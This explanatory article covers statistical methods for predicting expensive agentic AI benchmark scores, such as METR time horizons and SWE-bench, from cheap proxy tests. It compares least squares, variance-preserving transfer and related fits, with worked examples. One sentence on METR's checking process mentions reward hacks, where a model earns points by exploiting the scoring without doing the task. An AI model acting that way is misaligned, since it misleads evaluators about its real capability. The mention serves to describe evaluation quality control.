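# Predicting the highest AI capability scores from cheaper benchmarks

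## Why expensive scores are predicted from cheap ones

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Some benchmarks consist of short questions that a model answers in a single reply, and these are cheap and quick to run. Agentic benchmarks give the model a computer, some tools and a job of many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. They can take days to run, or weeks including the time people need to check the results. Analysts who want an agentic score early, or who lack the money and staff to measure it, therefore estimate it from scores on faster benchmarks. The choice of statistical method hardly changes the estimate for a mid-range model but can change it a great deal for the strongest models, which are usually the ones people ask about.

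The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the model's scores on public benchmarks were soon available. But many people wanted its time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes these measurements. According to the log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was posted on 20 February, and until then people had to infer it from other tests. The delay is longer for some models. After its May 2026 update, the same page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

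In this example, METR's test is the target benchmark, the expensive test whose score someone wants to predict. A proxy benchmark is any cheap test that helps predict that score. The analyst fits a rule to calibration models, which are models with known scores on both tests ("models that score this much on the proxy tend to score that much on the target"), and then applies it to the new model's proxy score to predict its target score.

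The tail is the highest values of the target score among a group of models. (Writers on AI safety also use the word for one model's rare behaviours.) Opus 4.6 was in the tail when it was released. METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2. No model METR had listed by then had scored that high, so an analyst's prediction rule had to extrapolate beyond every score used to fit it.

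### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures difficulty in human working time, not how long the model runs. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

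METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the *n*th root of the *n* times multiplied together), which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

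The model then attempts the same tasks, over a hundred of them, several times each. Long tasks defeat it more often than short ones, and METR draws a falling S-shaped curve, a logistic curve, through the successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. Written out, with *t* for the human time:

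$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\ln t)}}$$

The number *b* sets how steeply the chance of success drops as tasks get longer, and *a* sets where the drop occurs. The chance of success is one half when *b* ln *t* equals *a*, so the 50% time horizon is $e^{a/b}$. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is shorter, at $e^{(a-\ln 4)/b}$.

A single time horizon doesn't show how much a model's results vary among tasks of similar length. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task suite. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because they are self-contained and a program can check the answers. The human times are those of someone new to the project.

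METR's evaluations are slow mostly because of checking. METR first gets access to the model, then tries it on a small development set to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. It then runs every task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. These should take about a day, but METR has to restart some of them when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Software and staff then look for reward hacks, where the model got points by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and several reviewers decide each flagged run. METR estimates that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. It does not have enough staff to evaluate every release, and it skips some.

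As models improve, evaluators also have to keep paying for new tasks and for people to be timed on them. The tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so stronger models call for longer ones. Without enough hard tasks, there are too few failures to fit the curve reliably. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR's confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

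The highest scores may be biased as well as noisy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that errors in the human task times probably inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. One correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Scores also depend on which tasks are used. When METR switched to a larger suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The "true" score used to check a prediction is therefore itself an estimate, and a rough one for the most capable models.

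METR marked results above 16 hours as unreliable on its older task suite. Its update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, uses a newer suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the newer suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now manage tasks of about a working week. The 16-hour ceiling is therefore specific to the older suite, but measurement still takes labour, and longer tasks take more.

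### What the cheap tests save

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), a study of predicting agentic scores from ordinary question sets, lists the cost of running benchmarks on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table below shows six of its 23 benchmarks. The last column is calculated by multiplication.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Items | Cost per item | Cost of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
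| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real bugs in software projects | 500 | $1.19 | about $595 |
| SWT-Bench | Write tests that expose real bugs | 430 | $0.98 | about $421 |
| GAIA | Answer questions by browsing and using tools | 165 | $0.38 | about $63 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 28,084 | $0.006 | about $169 |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 2,384 | $0.009 | about $21 |
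| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 30 | $0.015 | about $0.45 |

One SWE-bench Verified item costs as much as about 130 GPQA items. Whole benchmarks differ less in cost, and all of MMLU costs more than all of GAIA because MMLU has so many items. The big savings come from using a small selection of cheap items. Song and colleagues mostly use 100, which would cost 90 cents at GPQA's price per item.

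A company that trains frontier models can also easily afford $595. Song and colleagues say that a single agentic evaluation can cost thousands of dollars. They rate all four of their agentic benchmarks as "high" in setup effort because each needs a working computer environment, whereas GPQA needs only calls to the model. For METR's time horizon, staff time is clearly the scarce resource. The argument for a proxy is strongest when someone wants many scores quickly, such as for every checkpoint of a model in training or for fifty models at once.

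### How closely the scores move together

A proxy is useful only if models that do well on it also tend to do well on the target. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Calculating it requires the standard deviation of each set, which measures how spread out the scores are and equals the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. Each score is converted to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the mean of its own set. The correlation is the average, across models, of the product of each model's two converted scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.

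Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a proxy and 20, 10, 40, 30 and 50 on a target. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of about 14, and their correlation is 0.8. The same model scores highest on both tests, but the bottom two models swap places on the target, as do the two above them.

A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, and here it is also 0.8. If the leader's target score rises from 50 to 90, the order stays the same, so the rank correlation is still exactly 0.8, even though the standard deviation of the target doubles to about 28. Rank correlation therefore doesn't measure how far ahead the leader is, which is what matters when studying the tail.

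The best-known figure on the subject comes from Epoch AI, which compared the benchmarks in its public database pair by pair and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (its description of the analysis counts 15). The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch used ranks because scores bunch up near a benchmark's maximum, which makes the relation between two benchmarks nonlinear. A correlation of 0.73 is high for tests of such different things, and it is the reason to attempt prediction. However, a model can still rank well above its expected place on one test and below it on another.

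The correlation of 0.73 is probably too high for the strongest models. Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks, and it warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlation. METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL of 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 of 2025, and almost any test will put those two in the right order. That doesn't help an analyst place a new model among its close rivals. The models that would help are scarce. METR logged a little over twenty additions between March 2025 and May 2026, and Song and colleagues had 14 models to work with. The main limitation they name is that the calibration models must resemble future models, and a record-breaking model differs from earlier ones in at least one respect.

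One can also ignore the proxies and forecast from release dates, by extending the trend in time horizons to, say, next spring. On METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is roughly sevenfold growth a year. The older task suite gave 165 days, or less than fivefold. Faisal gives about 3.6 months for the November update, which works out to tenfold. The main risk in such a forecast is that the trend will change or that developers will build something unexpected. Predicting from a proxy, by contrast, uses results from other tests that an existing model has already taken. Opus 4.6's measured horizon lay above the earlier trend line, so a forecast from its release date alone would have been too low.

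### Three questions for one set of predictions

Someone deciding whether a particular model needs stricter safeguards wants to know what that model will score. An official who has written a threshold into a rule may care more about how many models exceed it. Someone following the state of the art wants the best score in the group, whichever model it belongs to.

Best guesses for individual models are not enough to predict how many models will exceed a threshold or what the highest score will be, because each guess is the middle of a range. Suppose ten new models have identical proxy scores, the best guess for each is a time horizon of 10 hours, and the threshold is 12 hours. Counting the guesses above the threshold gives zero, and taking the largest guess gives a maximum of 10 hours. But if each model has a 30% chance of having a true time horizon above 12 hours, the expected number above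 the threshold is three. If the errors are also independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one model is above it.

Even if each of the ten predictions is the best available for its model, the count and the maximum will still come out too low, because both depend on the width of the ranges, which a list of best guesses omits. It also matters whether the prediction errors are independent. If all ten developers had trained their models in a way that the proxy doesn't measure, the ten errors would go in the same direction. The expected count would still be three, but the chance of at least one model above 12 hours could drop as far as 30%.

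## What the two methods do to high scores

Analysts usually predict a target score from a proxy score by fitting a straight line to the calibration models' results. Least-squares prediction and variance-preserving transfer are two ways to fit that line. Both lines pass through the point for the average model, but the least-squares line is flatter, so it predicts lower scores for the strongest models.

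### Two slopes through the same point

Let $x$ be a model's proxy score and $y$ its target score. Across the calibration models, the scores have means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$, and correlation $r$, which is positive for any useful pair of benchmarks. Whatever slope $b$ the analyst picks, the squared errors are smallest when the line passes through the point of means, because raising or lowering it by $c$ from there adds $c^2$ to their average. Both methods therefore use a line of this form:

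$$\hat y = \bar y + b\,(x - \bar x)$$

In least squares, the analyst picks the $b$ that makes the mean squared error as small as possible. Squaring the errors and averaging them over the calibration models gives

$$\text{MSE}(b) = s_y^2 - 2b\,r\,s_x s_y + b^2 s_x^2.$$

The correlation enters through the middle term, because the average product of the two scores' distances from their means is $r s_x s_y$. The expression is a parabola in $b$, with its lowest point at

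$$b_{\text{LS}} = r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}.$$

In variance-preserving transfer, the analyst instead requires the predictions to be as spread out as the target scores. Multiplying a set of scores by $b$ also multiplies its standard deviation by $b$, so $b s_x$ has to equal $s_y$:

$$b_{\text{VP}} = \frac{s_y}{s_x}$$

*The efficient, the intensive, and the productive* (2017), a study of emissions and population in cities, gives the two slopes in the same form and calls the steeper line the reduced major axis.

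The only difference between the slopes is the factor $r$. If a model's proxy score is $z$ standard deviations above the mean, variance-preserving transfer puts its target score $z$ standard deviations above the mean too, and least squares puts it only $rz$ above. The gap between the predictions is

$$(1-r)\,z\,s_y.$$

For a model two standard deviations above the mean, the two methods' predictions differ by 0.1 standard deviations of the target if the correlation is 0.95, and by 1 standard deviation if it is 0.5. *Bivariate least squares linear regression* (Caimmi, 2018) found the same dependence on scatter after fitting several kinds of line to the oxygen and iron content of stars. The lines agreed within their errors for samples with little scatter but disagreed for samples with a lot.

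The five models used earlier to explain correlation have mean scores of 70 on the proxy and 30 on the target. Because the standard deviations are equal, the slope is 0.8 for least squares and 1 for variance-preserving transfer. The actual target scores are 20, 10, 40, 30 and 50. Least squares predicts 14, 22, 30, 38 and 46, and variance-preserving transfer predicts 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The second method predicts the top score exactly, but its mean squared error over all five models is 80, against 72 for least squares. For a sixth model with a proxy score of 100, least squares would predict 54 and variance-preserving transfer would predict 60.

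Substituting each slope into the error formula gives a mean squared error of $(1-r^2)s_y^2$ for least squares and $2(1-r)s_y^2$ for variance-preserving transfer. At a correlation of 0.8, keeping the spread raises the error by only 11%. At 0.5, the error of variance-preserving transfer equals $s_y^2$, the same as ignoring the proxy and predicting the average for every model, and below 0.5 it is larger. Fontanari and Santos (2026), in *The Same Problem by Different Names*, point out that the reduced major axis has a non-zero slope even when the two variables are unrelated, because the slope depends only on their spreads. An analyst can therefore get a full range of predictions that look informative from a proxy unrelated to the target, and needs to check the correlation before using this method.

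### A worked example with a correlation of 0.8

A case with known answers helps in comparing the methods on the three questions. Suppose both scores are in standard units (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and follow a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. Each set of scores then follows a bell curve. Among models with the same proxy score $x$, target scores also follow a bell curve, with mean $0.8x$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$.

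A model with a proxy score of 2 has an expected target score of 1.6, which is the least-squares prediction, and a 25% chance of scoring above 2 on the target. Variance-preserving transfer predicts a target score of 2. Someone who read that as the median would put the chance of exceeding 2 at 50%, double the true figure.

The mean squared error over all models is 0.36 for least squares and 0.40 for variance-preserving transfer. The gap is small because the average includes many ordinary models for which the two predictions hardly differ. Among models with a proxy score of 2, the errors are 0.36 and 0.52, and at a proxy score of 3 they are 0.36 and 0.72. Variance-preserving transfer uses a steeper line, and its extra error grows with the square of the distance from the average, so it falls mainly on models in the tail.

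The steeper, variance-preserving line is better for estimating how many models score high. In this population, 2.28% of models have a target score above 2. The least-squares predictions have a standard deviation of 0.8, so a model needs a proxy score of 2.5 for its prediction to reach 2, and only 0.62% of predictions are above 2. The variance-preserving predictions have the full standard deviation of 1, and 2.28% of them are above 2.

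Variance-preserving transfer can correctly estimate how many models score high while misidentifying many of them. Out of 10,000 models, about 228 actually score above 2. Variance-preserving transfer also puts 228 above 2, but only about 98 of them belong there, and it misses the other 130. Least squares puts 62 above 2, of which about 40 belong there, and misses 188. It makes fewer mistakes in total (210 against 260), and almost all of them are missed models. An official who uses variance-preserving transfer to estimate how many companies a rule will affect gets a good estimate, but more than half of the models on the resulting list would not belong there.

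Even the count is reliable only for groups that resemble the calibration models, because a straight line of any slope gives the same prediction to models with the same proxy score. If the ten identically scoring models described earlier all had a proxy score of 2.1 here, each would again have a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold of 2, but least squares would count none of them above it and variance-preserving transfer would count all ten.

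In groups of twenty models drawn at random from the population, the highest target score averages 1.87, and so does the highest proxy score. The model that leads on the proxy has an expected target score of 0.8 times 1.87, or 1.49. This is lower than the average highest target score because a different model often leads on the target. The highest least-squares prediction also averages 1.49, which is correct for the proxy leader but nearly 0.4 too low for the best score in the group. The highest variance-preserving prediction averages 1.87, which is correct for the best score but too high for the proxy leader. At least one model has a target score above 2 in 37% of such groups, but at least one least-squares prediction is above 2 in only 12%.

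An analyst who has to report one number per model should use least squares when the question is about a particular model. Variance-preserving transfer is better for estimating the group's best score or how many of its models score above a threshold, provided that the group resembles the calibration models. In *Methods of Fitting a Straight Line to Data*, Hirsch and Gilroy (1984) gave similar advice for water resources. They recommended least squares for estimating individual values, and the variance-preserving line, which they called the line of organic correlation, for a set of estimates that needs the right variance.

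### Putting the missing scatter back

Least-squares predictions are too close together because they leave out the scatter of real models around the line. Regression plus noise restores this scatter by adding a random error to each prediction, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s_y\sqrt{1-r^2}$. In the worked example, the predictions have a variance of 0.64 and the noise has a variance of 0.36, so the total is 1, the same as for the true scores.

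| Method | Prediction for a proxy score of 2 | Mean squared error | Share of predictions above 2 | Average highest prediction among 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.62% | 1.49 |
| Variance-preserving transfer | 2.0 | 0.40 | 2.28% | 1.87 |
| Regression plus noise | 1.6 plus a random error | 0.72 | 2.28% | 1.87 |

Regression plus noise matches both the true share of scores above 2 (2.28%) and the true average maximum (1.87). Unlike variance-preserving transfer, it also reproduces the correlation of 0.8 between proxy and target, so the model with the highest proxy score sometimes doesn't have the highest target score. But the added noise makes the error for individual models much larger. Two analysts using the same data and method could predict 0.9 and 2.3 for the same model, so one random draw is not a sound basis for a decision about a single model.

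If the analyst repeats the draw thousands of times and keeps every result, the outcome is a predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible target score. The average draw for a model is its least-squares prediction, and the share of draws above a threshold $t$ is its exceedance probability. For model $i$, with least-squares prediction $\hat y_i$, this probability also has a formula:

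$$p_i = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - \hat y_i}{s_y\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The expected number of models above the threshold is the sum of the $p_i$. If the errors are independent, the probability that the best model in the group exceeds the threshold is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

The same set of draws is therefore enough to answer all three questions, and it gives the right expected count even for the ten models with identical proxy scores.

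Statisticians face a similar conflict when they estimate many related quantities, such as the effect of a treatment at each site of a large trial. They usually use the posterior mean, which averages the values that remain plausible given the data. This pulls estimates for extreme sites toward the centre, much as least squares does. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, note that posterior means are optimal under squared error but can do badly at ranking the sites or showing the spread of their effects. According to *Improving the Estimation of Site-Specific Effects and their Distribution in Multisite Trials* (2023), statisticians designed constrained Bayes and triple-goal estimates to correct for the lost spread.

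In *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006) accept that no single set of estimates can be best for individual values, ranks and distribution together. They favour reporting one set that does well on all three because it is easier to communicate. That compromise is sensible when readers will accept only one number per site, but an analyst who can report a distribution for each AI model doesn't need to make it.

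A predictive distribution needs more assumptions than a line. The relation has to be linear, the scatter has to be equally wide for weak and strong models, and the new models have to come from the same population as the old ones. To predict the count and the maximum, the analyst also has to know how strongly the errors are correlated. With only a few dozen calibration models, the slope and the scatter are uncertain, and a distribution that treats them as known will be too narrow.

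### From GPQA to SWE-bench

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected published scores for 34 models from 10 developers on SWE-bench Verified and on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. He predicted the science score from the coding score by least squares:

$$\text{GPQA} = 0.513 \cdot \text{SWE-bench} + 46.4, \qquad r = 0.72$$

An analyst trying to save money wants to predict SWE-bench from GPQA, the cheaper test, which reverses the published regression. The published coefficient, 0.513, is the correlation times the ratio of GPQA's standard deviation to SWE-bench's. Dividing the correlation, 0.72, by 0.513 inverts that ratio and gives the variance-preserving slope, 1.40. Multiplying 1.40 by 0.72 gives the least-squares slope, 1.01. An analyst might instead simply solve the published equation for SWE-bench, which gives a slope of 1 divided by 0.513, or 1.95.

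All three lines pass through the average scores, 79.7 on GPQA and 64.9 on SWE-bench. The highest GPQA score among the 34 models is Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94.3. From that score, least squares predicts a SWE-bench score of about 80, variance-preserving transfer about 85, and the inverted equation about 93. Gemini 3.1 Pro's listed SWE-bench score is 80.6.

The inversion is a mistake because the published line gives the average GPQA score of models with a given SWE-bench score. Solving it for SWE-bench gives the coding score at which models would average 94.3 on GPQA. But many models that score 94.3 on GPQA are unusually good at science questions for their coding level, so their coding scores are lower than the inverted line implies.

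In standard units, the correct least-squares prediction multiplies the proxy score by $r$, and the inversion divides by it. The inverted predictions are therefore more spread out than the real scores. For a model with a perfect GPQA score, the inversion would predict 104% on SWE-bench, which is impossible. Across the 34 models, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 12 points for least squares, 13 for variance-preserving transfer and 16 for the inversion. Predicting the average score for every model would give an error of 17 points.

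Inverting a line has legitimate uses. Caimmi connects the steeper line with inverse regression and derives it as the limiting case in which nearly all the error is in $x$. In that case, the line describes the underlying relation between the two quantities, which is a different aim from predicting a new model's score.

Amin also lists five models released after he had fixed his equation. Their GPQA scores give the following SWE-bench predictions.

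| Model | GPQA | SWE-bench, listed | Least squares | Variance-preserving | Inverted equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2 | 87.6 | 80 | 85 | 93 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 76 | 80 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.1 | 80.6 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.8 | 77.2 | 73 | 76 | 81 |
| GLM-5.1 | 86.0 | 77.8 | 71 | 74 | 77 |

Variance-preserving transfer is closer than least squares for all five models, with an average miss of 1.7 points against 5.6. Even the inverted equation does better than least squares, with an average miss of 4.0. Five models is a small sample, and one of them, GLM-5.1, has the same scores as GLM-5, which was already among the 34. Still, the least-squares predictions are too low for all five, which looks more like a shift in the population than chance. Older models often had weak coding scores for their level of science knowledge. OpenAI's o1-preview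 scored 73.3 on GPQA and 41.3 on SWE-bench, while the much later Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.1 and 79.6. The steeper lines probably did well because their extra slope happened to offset this change. Least squares has the smallest average error only for models from the same population as the calibration set.

The 34 models also show how predicted counts can be wrong when scores don't follow a bell curve. Fifteen of them scored above 75 on SWE-bench. Variance-preserving transfer predicts 11 and least squares predicts 6, so the steeper line is closer, as in the standardised example. Above 81, least squares is closer. It correctly predicts that no model scored that high, while variance-preserving transfer predicts five. This happens because the top five coding scores are bunched between 80.0 and 80.9. Matching the mean and standard deviation doesn't reproduce that bunching, and neither would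 a predictive distribution based on the bell curve.

The errors are not independent either. All eight Anthropic models among the 34 scored about 4 to 20 points higher on SWE-bench than least squares predicts from their GPQA scores. When Amin left out one developer at a time and predicted its GPQA scores from everyone else's, the average miss ranged from 6.5 points for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. Most of the scores also come from the developers themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI supply more than half of the models. An analyst who simulated five new Anthropic models with independent errors would badly underestimate the chance that all five beat their predictions.

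## When shrinking a prediction toward the average is right

Least squares gives the most accurate straight line for models like those in the calibration set, but its SWE-bench predictions were too low for all five later models. Pulling a high score toward the average can help or hurt, depending on how much of the score is noise and which group's average the analyst uses.

### How noise in the proxy flattens the line

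Suppose that each model has a true ability $X$ and that both tests measure it imperfectly. The model's proxy score $x$ and target score $y$ are

$$x = X + \varepsilon, \qquad y = \alpha + \beta X + \zeta.$$

The errors $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ average zero and are unrelated to ability and to each other. The true slope, $\beta$, is the rise in the expected target score for each extra unit of ability. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables model. "Error" here means anything that moves one score without moving the other, including lucky guesses and any real skill that only one of the tests measures.

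Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of true ability, $\delta^2$ the variance of the proxy's errors and $\nu^2$ the variance of the target's errors. The proxy's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from ability:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \delta^2}$$

The least-squares slope equals the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the proxy. Because the errors are unrelated, the covariance is $\beta\sigma^2$, and the slope is

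$$b_{\text{LS}} = \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \delta^2} = \beta R.$$

This flattening is called attenuation, and only noise in the proxy causes it. Noise in the target moves points up and down around the line and averages out, but noise in the proxy moves them sideways. The highest proxy scores are partly due to positive errors, which don't raise the same models' target scores. Fontanari and Santos show that regression to the mean in medicine has the same mathematics. A patient picked for a very high blood pressure reading one day will usually have a lower one the next, even without treatment.

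For prediction, a slope that is too flat usually doesn't need correcting. The analyst knows the new model's noisy score, not its true ability, so the useful line relates noisy scores to targets. Kukush and Senko (2020), in *Prediction in polynomial errors-in-variables models*, proved that least squares approaches the best possible prediction as the calibration set grows, provided that true ability and the errors are normally distributed. The result holds for polynomial curves as well as straight lines, and also when the two tests' errors are correlated, for example because one developer's training methods raise both scores. Kukush and Senko call corrected slopes "useless in the prediction problem" as long as the new case has the same kind of measurement error as the old ones.

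Their proof uses the best guess of true ability from a noisy score, which for a population with mean ability $\mu$ is

$$E[X \mid x] = (1-R)\,\mu + R\,x.$$

The guess is a weighted average of the population mean $\mu$ and the observed score. With a reliability $R$ of 0.8, the score gets 80% of the weight. Both $\mu$ and $R$ describe a particular population, so a line fitted to that population can predict inaccurately for a model from a different one.

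### The same score from a newer generation

Suppose an older generation of models has true abilities with mean 0 and variance 1. Both tests have an error variance of 0.25, the true slope is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0. The proxy's reliability is $1/1.25 = 0.8$, so the least-squares slope is 0.8. The observed scores have a variance of 1.25 on both tests, so the variance-preserving slope is 1. For a proxy score of 2.5, least squares predicts a target score of 2.0 and variance-preserving transfer predicts 2.5. The least-squares prediction is correct if the model belongs to the older generation.

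Now suppose the model belongs to a newer generation with mean ability 2 and variance 0.25, and the tests are as noisy as before. The reliability is now 0.25 divided by 0.5, or 0.5. The best guess of the model's ability is halfway between its group's mean of 2 and its score of 2.5, so its expected target score is 2.25. Least squares is 0.25 too low because it pulls the score toward the old average of 0. Variance-preserving transfer is 0.25 too high because it does not correct for luck.

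The correct prediction uses the true slope to carry the new group's mean across to the target, and then shrinks the model's score toward that mean:

$$\hat y = \alpha + \beta\left[\mu_{\text{new}} + R_{\text{new}}\,(x - \mu_{\text{new}})\right]$$

The two fitted lines are equally wrong at 2.5 but not at other scores.

| Proxy score of a newer model | Least squares | Variance-preserving | Correct expectation |
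|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.50 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.75 |

For newer models, variance-preserving transfer gives closer predictions when the score is below 2.5, and least squares gives closer predictions for the roughly 24% that score above it. Over the whole newer generation, the mean squared error is 0.58 for least squares, 0.50 for variance-preserving transfer and 0.375 for the correct formula. A comparison of the two methods on newer models could therefore favour either one, depending on whether it covers all of them or only the highest scorers. In the older generation, least squares had the lower error, at 0.45 against 0.50 for variance-preserving transfer.

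The steeper, variance-preserving line is again much better for counting high scores. About 7.9% of newer models have a target score above 3, and so do 7.9% of that line's predictions, compared with 0.7% of the least-squares predictions.

An analyst can estimate a new generation's mean and reliability once several of its models have been tested on the proxy. In the example, their scores would have a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5, and subtracting the known error variance of 0.25 leaves 0.25 as the variance of true ability. When only the first model has been tested, the analyst can't make these estimates and has to judge whether a score of 2.5 comes from an exceptional model of the old generation, in which case the prediction should be 2.0, or from an ordinary model of a new one. This is harder with real models because they improve gradually, without labelled generations.

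The old line can also fail when the models are the same and only the test has changed. Suppose an evaluator runs only a quarter of the proxy's questions to save money. If all the error came from the choice of questions, the error variance would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the reliability would fall to 0.5. An older-generation model with a score of 2.5 should then get a prediction of 1.25, but the old least-squares line would still give 2.0. In the simulations in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, predictions were too extreme when the new measurements were less precise than those used to fit the model, and too cautious when they were more precise. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, a review of clinical prediction models, describes a formal demonstration that differences in measurement error can harm predictions even if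 the population hasn't changed. The remedy it reports is to measure the predictors the same way in both places, which for a proxy benchmark means using the same questions, settings and number of attempts.

Only some kinds of error cause this problem. *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* (2026) distinguishes classical error, in which recorded values scatter around the true value, from Berkson error, in which true values scatter around the recorded value. Berkson error arises, for example, when a doctor records the prescribed dose and patients take slightly more or less. A calibration made under Berkson error carries over to another study. Benchmark scores are closer to the classical case, since models of equal ability can get different scores.

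### When the steeper line has the right slope

Variance-preserving transfer gave the right average for the newer generation because its slope happened to equal the true slope. In the errors-in-variables model, for a positive $\beta$, its slope is

$$b_{\text{VP}} = \beta\sqrt{\frac{1 + \nu^2/(\beta^2\sigma^2)}{1 + \delta^2/\sigma^2}}.$$

This equals $\beta$ only if $\nu^2 = \beta^2\delta^2$, that is, if noise is the same fraction of the signal on both tests. The predictions then also have the same variance as the target scores in any new group, however wide its range of ability. This is why the steeper line gave the correct count for the newer models.

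Fontanari and Santos criticise the method for this condition, which they call "remarkably stringent and generally unjustifiable" in biology. Their example is the relation between an animal's metabolic rate and its body mass. Time of day and the precision of gas measurements affect the measured metabolic rate, gut contents affect the measured mass, and there is no reason to expect the two sets of errors to match. The same objection applies to AI benchmarks, because a long agentic task can fail when a tool breaks, while short science questions have no equivalent source of error.

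If the target is proportionally noisier than the proxy, the variance-preserving line is too steep. Raising the target's error variance in the older generation from 0.25 to 1 increases the variance-preserving slope from 1 to 1.26 and leaves the least-squares slope at 0.8. For a newer generation with an average proxy score of 2 and a true average target score of 2, the variance-preserving line would predict about 2.5. Least squares would predict 1.6, which is slightly closer. But the target and proxy don't have to be equally noisy for the variance-preserving line to be the better of the two. By Fontanari and Santos's formula for the boundary, its slope is closer to the true one in this example as long as the target's error variance is below 0.8, or about three times the proxy's.

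Deming regression is the alternative for an analyst who knows the ratio of the error variances, $\lambda = \nu^2/\delta^2$. Least squares measures only vertical distances from the line. Deming regression allows each point to be off in both directions and gives less weight to distances along the noisier axis. Writing $s_{xy}$ for the covariance of the two scores, the slope is

$$b_\lambda = \frac{s_y^2 - \lambda s_x^2 + \sqrt{(s_y^2 - \lambda s_x^2)^2 + 4\lambda s_{xy}^2}}{2 s_{xy}}.$$

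With a target error variance of 1, the older generation has a proxy variance of 1.25, a target variance of 2 and a covariance of 1. The true ratio of the error variances is 4, and putting it into the formula gives the true slope of 1. Both of the simpler methods are special cases. A very large $\lambda$ is equivalent to assuming the proxy has no error and gives least squares, while setting $\lambda$ to the ratio of the observed variances gives the variance-preserving line. But a wrong ratio can give a less accurate slope than either method. Assuming equal error variances here would give a slope of 1.44.

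The analyst can't determine the ratio from the calibration scores alone. In the original example, both tests have a variance of 1.25 and the covariance is 1. Those numbers fit a true slope of 0.8 if all the noise is in the target, and fit 1.25 equally well if all of it is in the proxy. For a new generation that averages 2 on the proxy, the average target score could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.5. More calibration models of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range, so the analyst needs outside information about the errors.

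Knowing the proxy's error variance is enough to recover $\beta$, however noisy the target is, because the least-squares slope is $\beta R$ and can be divided by the reliability $R$. Fontanari and Santos prefer this correction, with a range of plausible reliabilities if the exact value is unknown. In the example, reliabilities from 0.7 to 0.9 would give slopes from 1.14 down to 0.89.

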